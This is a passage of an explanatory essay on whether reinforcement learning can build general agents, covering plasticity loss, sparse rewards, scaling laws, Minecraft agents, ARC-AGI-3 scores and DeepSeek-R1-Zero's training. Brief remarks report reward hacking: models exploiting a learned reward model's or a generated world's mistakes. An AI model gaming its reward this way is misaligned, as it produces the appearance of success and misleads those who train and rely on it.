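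The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning new things. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% by the 2,000th, no better than a much simpler linear model. The later tasks were no harder, but training had left the network less able to change.

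Their remedy was continual backpropagation. A network's random starting weights give training a variety of possible features to develop, but ordinary training uses up that variety. Continual backpropagation regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones, so part of the network is always ready to learn.

For forgetting, Sutton wants every weight to have its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it. Weights that store settled knowledge would barely change, while others would adapt quickly. *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets out an algorithm for this that Sutton published in 1992, called IDBD. For a simple linear predictor, its main steps are

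$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,x_i h_i,\qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i},\qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,\delta\,x_i$$

Here $\delta$ is the prediction error, $x_i$ an input, $w_i$ its weight and $\alpha_i$ that weight's step size. The trace $h_i$ records which way the weight has recently been moving, and $\theta$ controls how quickly the step size changes. If the new correction $\delta x_i$ points the same way as $h_i$, the weight has been moving too slowly, so its step size grows. If they point in opposite directions, the weight is probably being adjusted in response to noise, so its step size shrinks.

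If $\theta\,\delta\,x_i h_i$ is 0.1 for a useful input and −0.1 for a useless one on each of 20 examples, the useful input's step size grows by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, while the useless input's shrinks to 14% of its original value. The useful input's weight then moves 55 times as far as the other in response to the same correction.

Oak Lab's first research post extended this idea to neural networks with an algorithm called NetworkIDBD. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the algorithm learned the real pattern in noisy data, whereas stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, also fit the noise. This is the company's only reported technical result so far. It supports one part of the plan but does not involve an agent that forms abstractions or uses them to plan.

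### Learning without stored experience

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each moment once and then discard it. This saves memory and computation, but the methods that did most to reduce the experience needed to learn Atari games, MuZero Reanalyze and EfficientZero, both learned repeatedly from stored games. Oak Lab is giving up that advantage, and real experience is much slower to collect than games on a computer.

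Learning from a stream is also unstable. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a study in robotics, tests training methods that limit how far a single surprising moment can move the network. One of them caps the step size at

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\,\max(|\delta|,1)\,\lVert z\rVert_1}$$

where $\delta$ is the error, $\kappa$ is a constant and $z$ is an eligibility trace, a fading record of how recent outputs depended on each weight. The trace lets a reward affect the weights behind earlier actions even though the agent has discarded the experience itself. With $\kappa = 2$, an error of 5 and a trace of total size 100, the step size can be at most 0.001. An error twice as large would halve that limit.

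Sutton and Javed's long-term target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current hardware. Sutton's estimate assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, or about a hundredfold in ten years, so the same agent would have to run on 2,000 watts today. Javed thinks the right algorithms could already use less power than that, but Oak Lab has not demonstrated it. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and thinks the large laboratories are too committed to their products to accept this.

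## Whether reward alone can train a general agent

Silver's company plans to train a general agent by reward, without pretraining. Karpathy told Patel that an agent that starts by hitting keys and clicking at random is "never going to get something off the ground". Whether he is right depends on how the agent finds its first rewards, where its tasks come from and how much compute it has.

### Finding the first reward

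Suppose a task needs 20 right choices in a row, each from 10 options, and gives no reward until all 20 are right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts. At a billion attempts a second, the first success would take about 3,000 years on average. A prior that favours the right choices makes an enormous difference, because the chances multiply:

| Chance of each right choice | Chance of all 20 | Average attempts for one success |
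|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (random) | $0.1^{20}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 0.5 | $0.5^{20}$ | about 1 million |
| 0.9 | $0.9^{20}$ | about 8 |

The agent can succeed even if the prior is badly wrong about one choice. If the prior assigns a probability of 0.9 to 19 of the 20 right choices and 0.001 to the other, the agent still succeeds about once in 7,400 attempts. This partly answers Silver and Sutton's worry that human ideas will hold agents back, since an agent with a human prior can still find one unconventional step. But if the solution departs from human practice at every step, and the prior assigns each right choice a probability of 0.01, success becomes far less likely than with random choices.

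A reward that comes late is a much smaller problem than one that almost never comes. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the cost of delay separately. Their agent labelled handwritten digits and received each reward immediately, but they made the training algorithm give earlier choices some of the credit too, as it would have to if rewards might arrive late. They showed that the noise in each update is approximately

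$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

where $h$ is the horizon, roughly the number of steps over which the algorithm spreads the credit. $\Sigma$ is the noise that comes with the task, and $\Pi$ reflects the noise from crediting the wrong choices. The number in brackets is 0 when $h$ is 1, 8.1 when $h$ is 10, and 98 when $h$ is 100.

An algorithm can average out noise by using more experience, so for long horizons the experience needed should grow in proportion to $h$. Experiments with horizons of up to 256 steps mostly confirmed this. A horizon ten times longer therefore requires about ten times as much experience, whereas if ten more choices are added to the chain of 20, a random agent needs 10 billion times as much. Hilton and colleagues left out exploration, so their result covers only the effect of delay.

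### Making reward less rare

A curriculum can break the chain into short pieces. If training starts with the first 19 choices already made, the agent needs about ten attempts to find the last one. Once it has learned that choice, training can start one choice earlier, and so on back to the beginning. The whole task then takes about 200 attempts. But someone must already know a solution, or a program must build each task backwards from its goal, as AdA's task generator did.

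Self-play creates easier versions of a task without anyone needing to know the solution, because a beginner can beat another beginner. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. With each step up in board size, it took four times as much computation to improve on random play and seven times as much to reach perfect play.

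At that rate, perfect play on the largest board takes about 120,000 times as much computation as on the smallest, while the number of ways to fill the cells with black, white or nothing grows by a factor of about $10^{34}$. Self-play and tree search together therefore avoid nearly all of the blind search.

Curiosity methods reward an agent for novelty when the environment gives it no reward. In random network distillation, which OpenAI introduced in 2018, a fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. Its predictions are poor on unfamiliar screens and improve with repetition, so adding the prediction error to the reward draws the agent towards new places. The method beat the average human score at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where MuZero scored 0. Go-Explore stored the situations it had reached, returned to promising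 ones and explored from there. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57, which also used novelty rewards, exceeded the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games.

Curiosity works well in these games because they contain a limited number of new places, and finding them often leads to reward. A web browser offers unlimited novelty, since every random string typed into a search box can bring up an unfamiliar page, but almost none of those pages help the agent complete a task such as booking a flight.

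Rare reward is an obstacle in principle only when an agent can't tell whether a failed attempt came close to success. With a combination lock, for example, no learning algorithm can do better than guess. Most useful tasks have some structure that an agent could exploit, so finding their rewards is largely an engineering problem. In office tasks, though, much of that structure consists of human conventions, which an agent does not learn by being rewarded for novelty.

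### Where the tasks would come from

In Go, self-play supplies an endless curriculum because it needs only fixed rules and a program that determines the winner. Office work has no such curriculum, so to train an agent from scratch to handle expense claims, designers would have to simulate receipts, company policies and colleagues who answer questions, and find a way to check whether each payment was correct.

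Self-play would help only a little. One copy of the agent could submit fraudulent claims for another to detect, but the fraud they invented might not resemble what people do. If the copies also exchanged messages, nothing would make their language converge on English. This matters because an agent doing office work has to share conventions with its colleagues, whereas a Go program can win in a style no human uses.

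Ngo (2020), in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, asked how common it is for an environment to lead a learning system to general intelligence. Under what he called the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would, while under the hard paths hypothesis, few would, and most agents would get stuck with narrow skills. Training changes the weights in small steps, so even if a generally intelligent agent would score highest, there also has to be a route to general intelligence along which those steps usually improve the score.

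Ngo took the hard paths hypothesis seriously because of the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and StarCraft to require more general intelligence than they did, but the programs built to play them were each good at only one game. Human evolution shows that at least one environment can produce general intelligence, but not that such environments are common, since anyone able to ask how common they are must have evolved in one.

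Ngo proposed a thought experiment to get around this. Another species is given as many neurons as a human, with no added weight or energy use, and its brain then evolves for 100 million years. He expected that most species would still not become capable of advanced mathematics. Some are too solitary to benefit much from communication, and others have no limbs suited to complex tools. If he is right, designers of artificial worlds may have to include features whose importance nobody yet understands.

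One reader objected that environments were not what limited AI in 2020. The reader argued that OpenAI's Universe had not failed for lack of tasks, and that more Atari games would not have helped agents that couldn't solve the existing ones. Ngo accepted that his claim was much weaker for the present and said he was mainly concerned with coming decades. He asked whether researchers with 10,000 times the computation and algorithms ten years more advanced would know what to train on.

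GPT-3 was a more serious challenge to Ngo's argument, because predicting ordinary text had produced fairly general abilities without a specially designed environment. He agreed that this suggested the environment mattered less than he had thought, though he doubted that prediction alone would produce reasoning. The result also favours training on text over training in worlds built from nothing, because text already contains the language that a population of agents would have to invent.

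In the AXRP podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Ngo said that a system can memorise rules of thumb in a narrow domain but needs something more general to handle a wide range of environments. XLand and Kinetix support this, though only for new tasks from the same family as the training tasks.

### Worlds generated by a learned model

Learned world models might provide this variety without designers having to program it. Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description, frame by frame, as a person or an agent moves around in it. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found that world models trained on recorded data follow the same types of power law as language models. Laboratories can therefore plan larger world models much as they plan larger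 language models.

Generated worlds solve only part of the problem. A model like Genie 3 produces scenery and events, but someone still has to choose the agent's goal and check whether the agent achieved it. Its worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes, which is too short for most jobs. An agent trained to earn reward may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as a locked door that disappears when the agent looks away.

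The Genie models also learn from video that people made. The first used recordings of people playing platform games. An agent trained inside a world that Genie generates could start from random weights and never see a demonstration, but what it learned about doors and kitchens would still come from human recordings. Training agents this way would ease the shortage of environments, but it would give up the aim of learning without human data.

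Running such a world also takes a lot of computation. Hilton and colleagues write the total computation for training as proportional to $(N+N_e)E$, where $N$ is the number of parameters in the agent, $E$ is the number of steps, and $N_e$ is the number of parameters in a network that would take as much computation to run as the world. If the agent has 100 million parameters and $N_e$ is 10 billion, running the world takes 99% of the computation.

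Building varied physical worlds is an engineering problem, but engineering alone cannot supply information about human conventions. That has to come from people, even if only from the customers an agent practises on.

Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated how much more experience an agent needs than a person to learn a one-against-one version of Dota 2. They extrapolated their results to a network of unlimited size. A person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as this network would after 5 billion steps, so they estimated that the network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much experience. At the same ratio, an agent would need between a century and a millennium of practice to learn a job that takes a person a year. A company could divide this practice among many copies of the agent, but at first every copy would respond to customers almost at random. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates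 the agent's disadvantage, because people bring earlier knowledge to the game.

### How much computation the agents had

The best-known game-playing systems had about as much computation as GPT-3, so a shortage of it can't explain why they stayed narrow.

| System | Year | Operations in training | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about $2\times10^{23}$ | 0.7 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | about $2\times10^{23}$ | 0.7 |
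| OpenAI Five | 2019 | $6.7\times10^{22}$ | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $3.1\times10^{23}$ | 1 |
| AdA | 2023 | about $2\times10^{21}$ | 0.007 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $2.1\times10^{25}$ | 68 |

The figures for OpenAI Five, GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Epoch AI. The AlphaGo Zero figure is based on Alex Lyzhov's comparison, cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), that GPT-3 needed 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero. The AlphaStar estimate is from a comment by Lyzhov (2021) on his post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. The AdA figure is DeepMind's published computation per step multiplied by 100 billion steps. It excludes smaller uses of computation, such as selecting tasks.

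These numbers are rough. In *AI and compute* (2018), OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, and by some estimates AlphaGo Zero used more compute than GPT-3. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first systems to use more than $10^{23}$ operations, and that no language model did so until 2020. They listed no later game-playing system above that level, so they must have used a lower figure for AlphaStar than Lyzhov did.

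AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of computation, but AlphaGo Zero learned only Go, while GPT-3 could attempt almost any task involving text. More computation spent on Go would not have taught AlphaGo Zero other tasks. XLand was designed to train agents on a wide range of tasks in generated worlds, but DeepMind never tested this approach at the scale of the leading language models. AdA, trained this way, used about a hundredth of AlphaGo Zero's computation, and GPT-4, from the same year, used about 10,000 times as much as AdA.

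More computation would also have produced less learning than it does with text, because an agent has to use some of it to produce its own experience. By DeepMind's figures, AdA used about five sixths of its computation to choose actions and a sixth to learn from the results, though inefficient software may account for part of this.

### Whether reinforcement learning scales predictably

Part of the case for GPT-3 was that OpenAI could forecast the gains from a larger model. Jones found similarly predictable gains in Hex. Over the main part of training, ten times the computation added about 500 Elo points, and an agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. Jones also found that an agent with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search during play to play equally well. *AlphaZero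 Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results by Neumann and Gros for the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

Single-player games are harder to analyse because their scores don't rise smoothly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with intrinsic performance, $I$, the least computation that any of their models needed to reach that score. They found that

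$$\frac{1}{I^{a}}=\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{b}+\left(\frac{E_0}{E}\right)^{c}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $E$ is the number of steps of experience, and the other symbols are constants fitted to each game. The first term is the limit set by the size of the network and the second is the limit set by its experience. If the network is too small, more experience eventually stops helping.

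This has nearly the same form as the law for language models. The best network size grew as computation raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task, compared with about 0.5 for language. But for the same computation, the best network was usually smaller than for language, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues suspect the reason is longer horizons, which increase the experience that a network of a given size needs. A network for Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as one of the same size for labelling digits with no delay.

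RL networks have also usually been shallow, with two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones, up to 1,024 layers, to control simulated robots and human figures. They gave the agents no demonstrations or designed rewards, only goals such as reaching a place in a maze. Their method, contrastive RL, lets an agent learn from attempts that miss the goal. For each action, a network called the critic has to pick out a state that the agent later reached from among states taken from other attempts. Its error is

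$$-\log\frac{e^{f(s,a,g)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where $f$ scores how well action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a possible goal, $g$ is the state the agent really reached, and the sum covers all the candidates. With four candidates and equal scores, the critic gives the right one a probability of 25%. If the right one's score is higher by 2, the probability rises to 71%. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic scores highly for the goal it has been set. Every attempt teaches the agent how to get somewhere, even if it's the wrong place.

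Increasing the network's depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied performance by 2 to 5 in tasks with robot arms, by more than 20 in some long mazes, and by more than 50 in some tasks with a human figure. Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers the figure fell or threw itself towards the target, with 16 it walked upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a maze wall. More standard RL methods gained nothing from extra depth, so network size was not the only thing holding them back.

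Wang and colleagues also tested whether a deeper network could make up for poor exploration. They trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep and explored widely, but both did about equally poorly when the collector was shallow and explored badly.

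## How the two kinds of agent fare in unfamiliar games

Exploration is much harder in Minecraft than in a maze. A player starts with nothing in a large, randomly generated world. To get a diamond, the player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone for a better one, find and smelt iron, and make an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Some Minecraft agents have learned from videos of people playing, others from reward alone, and others from a language model's knowledge.

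### Learning from videos of people

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's attempt to do for actions what GPT-3 had done for text. OpenAI collected about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so OpenAI also paid people to play while software recorded their actions. The team used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to work out each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the later frames show the result. If the view swings left, for example, the player probably moved the mouse left.

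This network identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy. The team used it to label all the videos, then trained a second network, with half a billion parameters, to imitate the labelled play. The imitator could cut down trees and craft simple items, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. OpenAI then trained it with RL, rewarding it for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. As with AlphaStar, a penalty kept the agent close to the behaviour it had learned from people. It eventually made a diamond pickaxe in about 2.5% of ten-minute games.

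RL from random weights made almost no progress with the same controls. Cutting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even when the agent is already facing a tree. An agent that attacks at random half the time would do this on average once in $2^{60}$ (about $10^{18}$) attempts. This experiment is the cleanest comparison of the two approaches in Minecraft, though it tested only one RL method.

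### How DreamerV3 learns from its own predictions

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 other tasks. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2025.

DreamerV3 has a learned dynamics model, a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward. The dynamics model keeps a memory $h_t$ of the game so far. It uses this memory to guess a compact code for the next screen, then computes the code again after seeing the screen:

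$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},z_{t-1},a_{t-1}),\qquad \hat z_t\sim p(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad z_t\sim q(\cdot\mid h_t,x_t)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x_t$ the real screen, $\hat z_t$ the guess and $z_t$ the code computed from the screen. The training objective brings the guess and the code closer together. It also trains the model to reconstruct the screen from the code, and to predict the reward and whether the game continues. Like EfficientZero, DreamerV3 can therefore learn from every screen, even when the reward is 0.

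Once the guesses are good enough, the policy can practise without the game. Each practice run starts from a moment in stored real play. The policy chooses an action, the dynamics model guesses the next code and reward, and the policy chooses again, for 15 steps. The critic estimates the reward that would follow after that. DreamerV3 combines these predictions into a return for each imagined step:

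$$R_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\left[(1-\lambda)v_{t+1}+\lambda R_{t+1}\right]$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $v$ the critic's estimate and $c$ the predicted chance that the game continues. The constants are $\gamma=0.997$ and $\lambda=0.95$.

Suppose the agent imagines finding iron two steps ahead. The first step brings no reward, the second brings 1, and the critic expects another 0.5 afterwards. If the game is sure to continue, the return from the second step is $1+0.997\times0.5$, or about 1.50. Suppose also that the critic's estimate was 0.3 at the starting point and 0.2 after the first step. The return from the first step is then $0.997\times(0.05\times0.2+0.95\times1.50)$, or about 1.43. This is higher than the 0.3 the critic expected, so training makes the first action more likely. In the real game, the policy acts without the search that MuZero runs before each move.

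In the 2023 experiments, DreamerV3 found at least one diamond within 100 million steps (about 58 days of play at normal speed) in 24 of 40 training runs. Several changes made the task easier. DreamerV3 received a reward the first time it obtained each of 12 items leading up to the diamond, it could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke much faster than in the ordinary game. The faster block breaking removed most of the difficulty that had stopped OpenAI's agent at its first tree.

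### Voyager writes programs

*Voyager* (2023) used GPT-4 to play Minecraft without changing the model's weights. GPT-4 receives a written description of the agent's surroundings and inventory, proposes a task and writes a short program to carry it out. If the program fails, GPT-4 uses the error message to revise it. When another call to GPT-4 judges that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program in a skill library. A later program for making an iron pickaxe can reuse the one for smelting iron.

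GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing programs that call commands human programmers wrote for walking, mining and crafting. It doesn't control the mouse or keyboard. It also learned a great deal about the game in pretraining, since the internet has many guides to it.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Screen images | Screen images, inventory and health | Text about surroundings and inventory |
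| Actions | Mouse and keyboard, 20 times a second | A short list, with one action for each item to craft | Programs that call ready-made commands |
| Experience | 70,000 hours of video, then RL | About 1,400 hours of its own play per run | 160 rounds of prompting, after GPT-4's pretraining |
| Main human contribution | Videos, recorded keypresses, rewards for items | Rewards for items, simplified controls | GPT-4's training text, control commands |
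| Result | Diamond pickaxe in about 2.5% of ten-minute games | A diamond in 24 of 40 training runs | Diamond tools in one of three runs |

These results can't be used to rank the three systems because the tests differed. OpenAI measured how often a finished agent succeeded in a short game, while DreamerV3's figure counts runs that found a diamond at any point during weeks of simulated play. Voyager avoided almost all of the game's physical difficulty. OpenAI's agent needed a large archive of human play, DreamerV3 needed an easier version of the controls, and Voyager needed a model that had already learned the recipes.

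*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3 that learned from a fixed set of recorded human play and then practised inside its own predictions of the game. It used ordinary mouse and keyboard controls and never played the real game during training. Its designers also gave it a list of subtasks to follow in order. It found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long test games. This is an early result with a low success rate, but it suggests that practice in a learned model doesn't have to start from scratch.

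### Games without instructions

GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft makes that game a poor test of adaptation. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, uses newly designed games that contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the recognition that something is pursuing a goal. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and use different mechanics.

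Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed it. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it, not that a typical person solves them all. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it on their first attempt.

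An agent's score on a level is the square of the ratio between the human baseline and the agent's number of actions, with a cap on the credit for beating people. If people need 20 actions and the agent needs 40, it scores $(20/40)^2=25\%$. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 in a five-level game. An agent that completes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people need, then gets stuck, scores $25\%\times6/15=10\%$ for the game.

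This scoring heavily penalises learning from many trials. The official test also stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. A preview in 2025 allowed more actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the preview's time limits permitted up to 96,000 per game.

An RL agent called StochasticGoose won the preview. It trained a small network to predict which actions would change the screen, so that it could skip the others. In one game it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned what was clickable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that it completed 18 levels, used 255,964 actions and scored 12.58%. An entry that used a language model completed only five levels but scored 8.04%, because it used far fewer actions (11,890).

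StochasticGoose has the best-documented score of any agent trained by RL without a language model, but the score came from three private preview games and isn't directly comparable with later ones. The agent also had to learn each game from almost nothing. An agent like AdA, which learns how to adapt before the test, would better represent learning from scratch, but none of the leading entries that ARC Prize described were like this.

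Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, had switched to a language model by June 2026. ARC Prize reported that the top three entries at that stage of its 2026 contest all ran small open language models. Tufa's entry, The Duck, examined the game by writing and running Python code. The team found that its hand-designed tools made the model play worse, while better base models improved its play. Tufa won the contest in December with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

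### How language models improved

The leading commercial models started far behind people on ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. The best score rose to 7.78% in July, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Scores since then depend strongly on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

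| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.78% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The December figures come from Faisal's report on the contest. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

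The adapter can't be the whole explanation for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, although Constantin (2026) attributed the score to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The 37-point gap shows how much memory matters. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same kind of memory tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. But Sol had scored only 13.33% even on the easier public games, so its tripled score was still far below Astra's. People also remember earlier moves, so letting a model do the same seems reasonable, but the standard harness is still better for comparing models from different companies.

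With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra reached the end of the games. It used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

Other teams had built this procedure into their software. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), the agent writes a Python program that imitates the game. For example, if pressing "right" moves a blue block one square, the agent writes a function that adds 1 to the block's column and checks it against every move so far. If the block once stayed still beside a grey square, the agent adds a rule about grey squares. It can then search for a winning series of moves inside the program before using any real actions.

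With GPT-5.5, this agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. The model scored below 1% in the official test that spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The public games are easier and the agent's designers could study them, so the difference between the two scores doesn't show exactly how much the program helped.

The agent plans with a model of its environment, as MuZero does. But a language model can write a plausible rule after a few observations, while MuZero and DreamerV3 adjust millions of weights over many examples. Pretraining helps even though the games contain no language, because it supplies programming skill and many ideas about how games work.

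Those ideas can also mislead the agent. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that a language model has strong expectations from arcade and video games about what objects mean and what counts as progress. If it mistakes a hazard for a goal, it may interpret each new result as support for the mistake. An agent without such expectations would avoid this error but would usually need far more actions to learn anything.

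As with AdA, the comparison with people doesn't account for earlier training, which for a language model may include similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation suspected that models had trained on material from its earlier benchmarks, and deliberately made the new private games different from the public ones. The leading models had also gone through extensive RL, so their success is evidence that pretraining followed by RL works better than RL alone, but not that pretraining alone would be enough.

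### Instructions and fast control

ARC-AGI-3 waits for the player to move, so a model can think for as long as it needs. It also gives the player no instructions. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent, works under more ordinary conditions. It plays 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and follows a user's requests. According to the SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent is built on Gemini, which lets it converse, interpret pictures and reason about a broad goal. The first SIMA could follow only simple commands. DeepMind trained both agents on recordings of people playing.

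SIMA 2 can then improve in a game for which it has no human recordings. Gemini proposes a task, SIMA 2 attempts it, and Gemini scores the attempt. SIMA 2 trains on these scored attempts and tries again. DeepMind has also tested this process in worlds generated by Genie 3. The SIMA Team says the agent learns new skills "from scratch", meaning without demonstrations of those skills, though it does not start from random weights. Gemini chooses the tasks and decides the reward, which people did for DreamerV3. If Gemini scores a failed attempt as a success, SIMA 2 will learn to repeat the failure.

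SIMA 2 therefore demonstrates breadth more than skill gained through long practice. When DeepMind announced it, the company acknowledged that it still had difficulty with very long tasks and precise keyboard and mouse control. OpenAI's much smaller Minecraft network chose an action 20 times a second, and DreamerV3 also acts without reasoning first. Voyager left quick movements to ordinary code.

Learning from scratch still suits a fast game with a clear score and a simulator that takes little compute, because the finished policy is small and the agent can make millions of mistakes while training. Language models better suit a new game in which the agent must limit its actions, or a user who keeps changing the task, but their reasoning is expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game.

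## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to a pretrained model

The language models that did best on ARC-AGI-3 had gone through extensive RL after pretraining. If RL gave them new ways to solve problems, human text was only their starting point. If it mostly made them better at using what they had learned from text, the text may still limit them. Since 2025 researchers have tested which is true mainly on mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers.

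### What "zero" now means

In AlphaGo Zero, "zero" meant that the program learned from no human games. The word has a weaker meaning in language model projects, where training starts from a model pretrained on human text. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, went straight from pretraining to RL, without supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Absolute Zero, a university project, also did without human-written questions.

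| | Pretraining on human text | Human examples after pretraining | Source of tasks | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | None | None | Self-play under human rules | Result of the game |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens | None | Mostly human exams and competitions | Known answers and software tests |
| Absolute Zero | Yes | One trivial program | The model itself | Running the code |

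### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a base model with 671 billion parameters that had learned from web pages and e-books. Much of this text was mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had therefore seen a great deal of written reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. The company left human-written solutions out of the next stage because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model could find, which is close to Silver and Sutton's argument.

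DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between set markers. A program rewarded the model for using the markers and for getting the answer right. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these questions because it had found that language models learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes during long training.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

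$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage $A$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward.

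This is why the base model matters so much. If the model gets a question right 15% of the time, 93% of groups contain at least one right answer, but at a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 2% do.

A second formula limits how far each group can move the model. For each answer, training increases

$$\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)-\beta D$$

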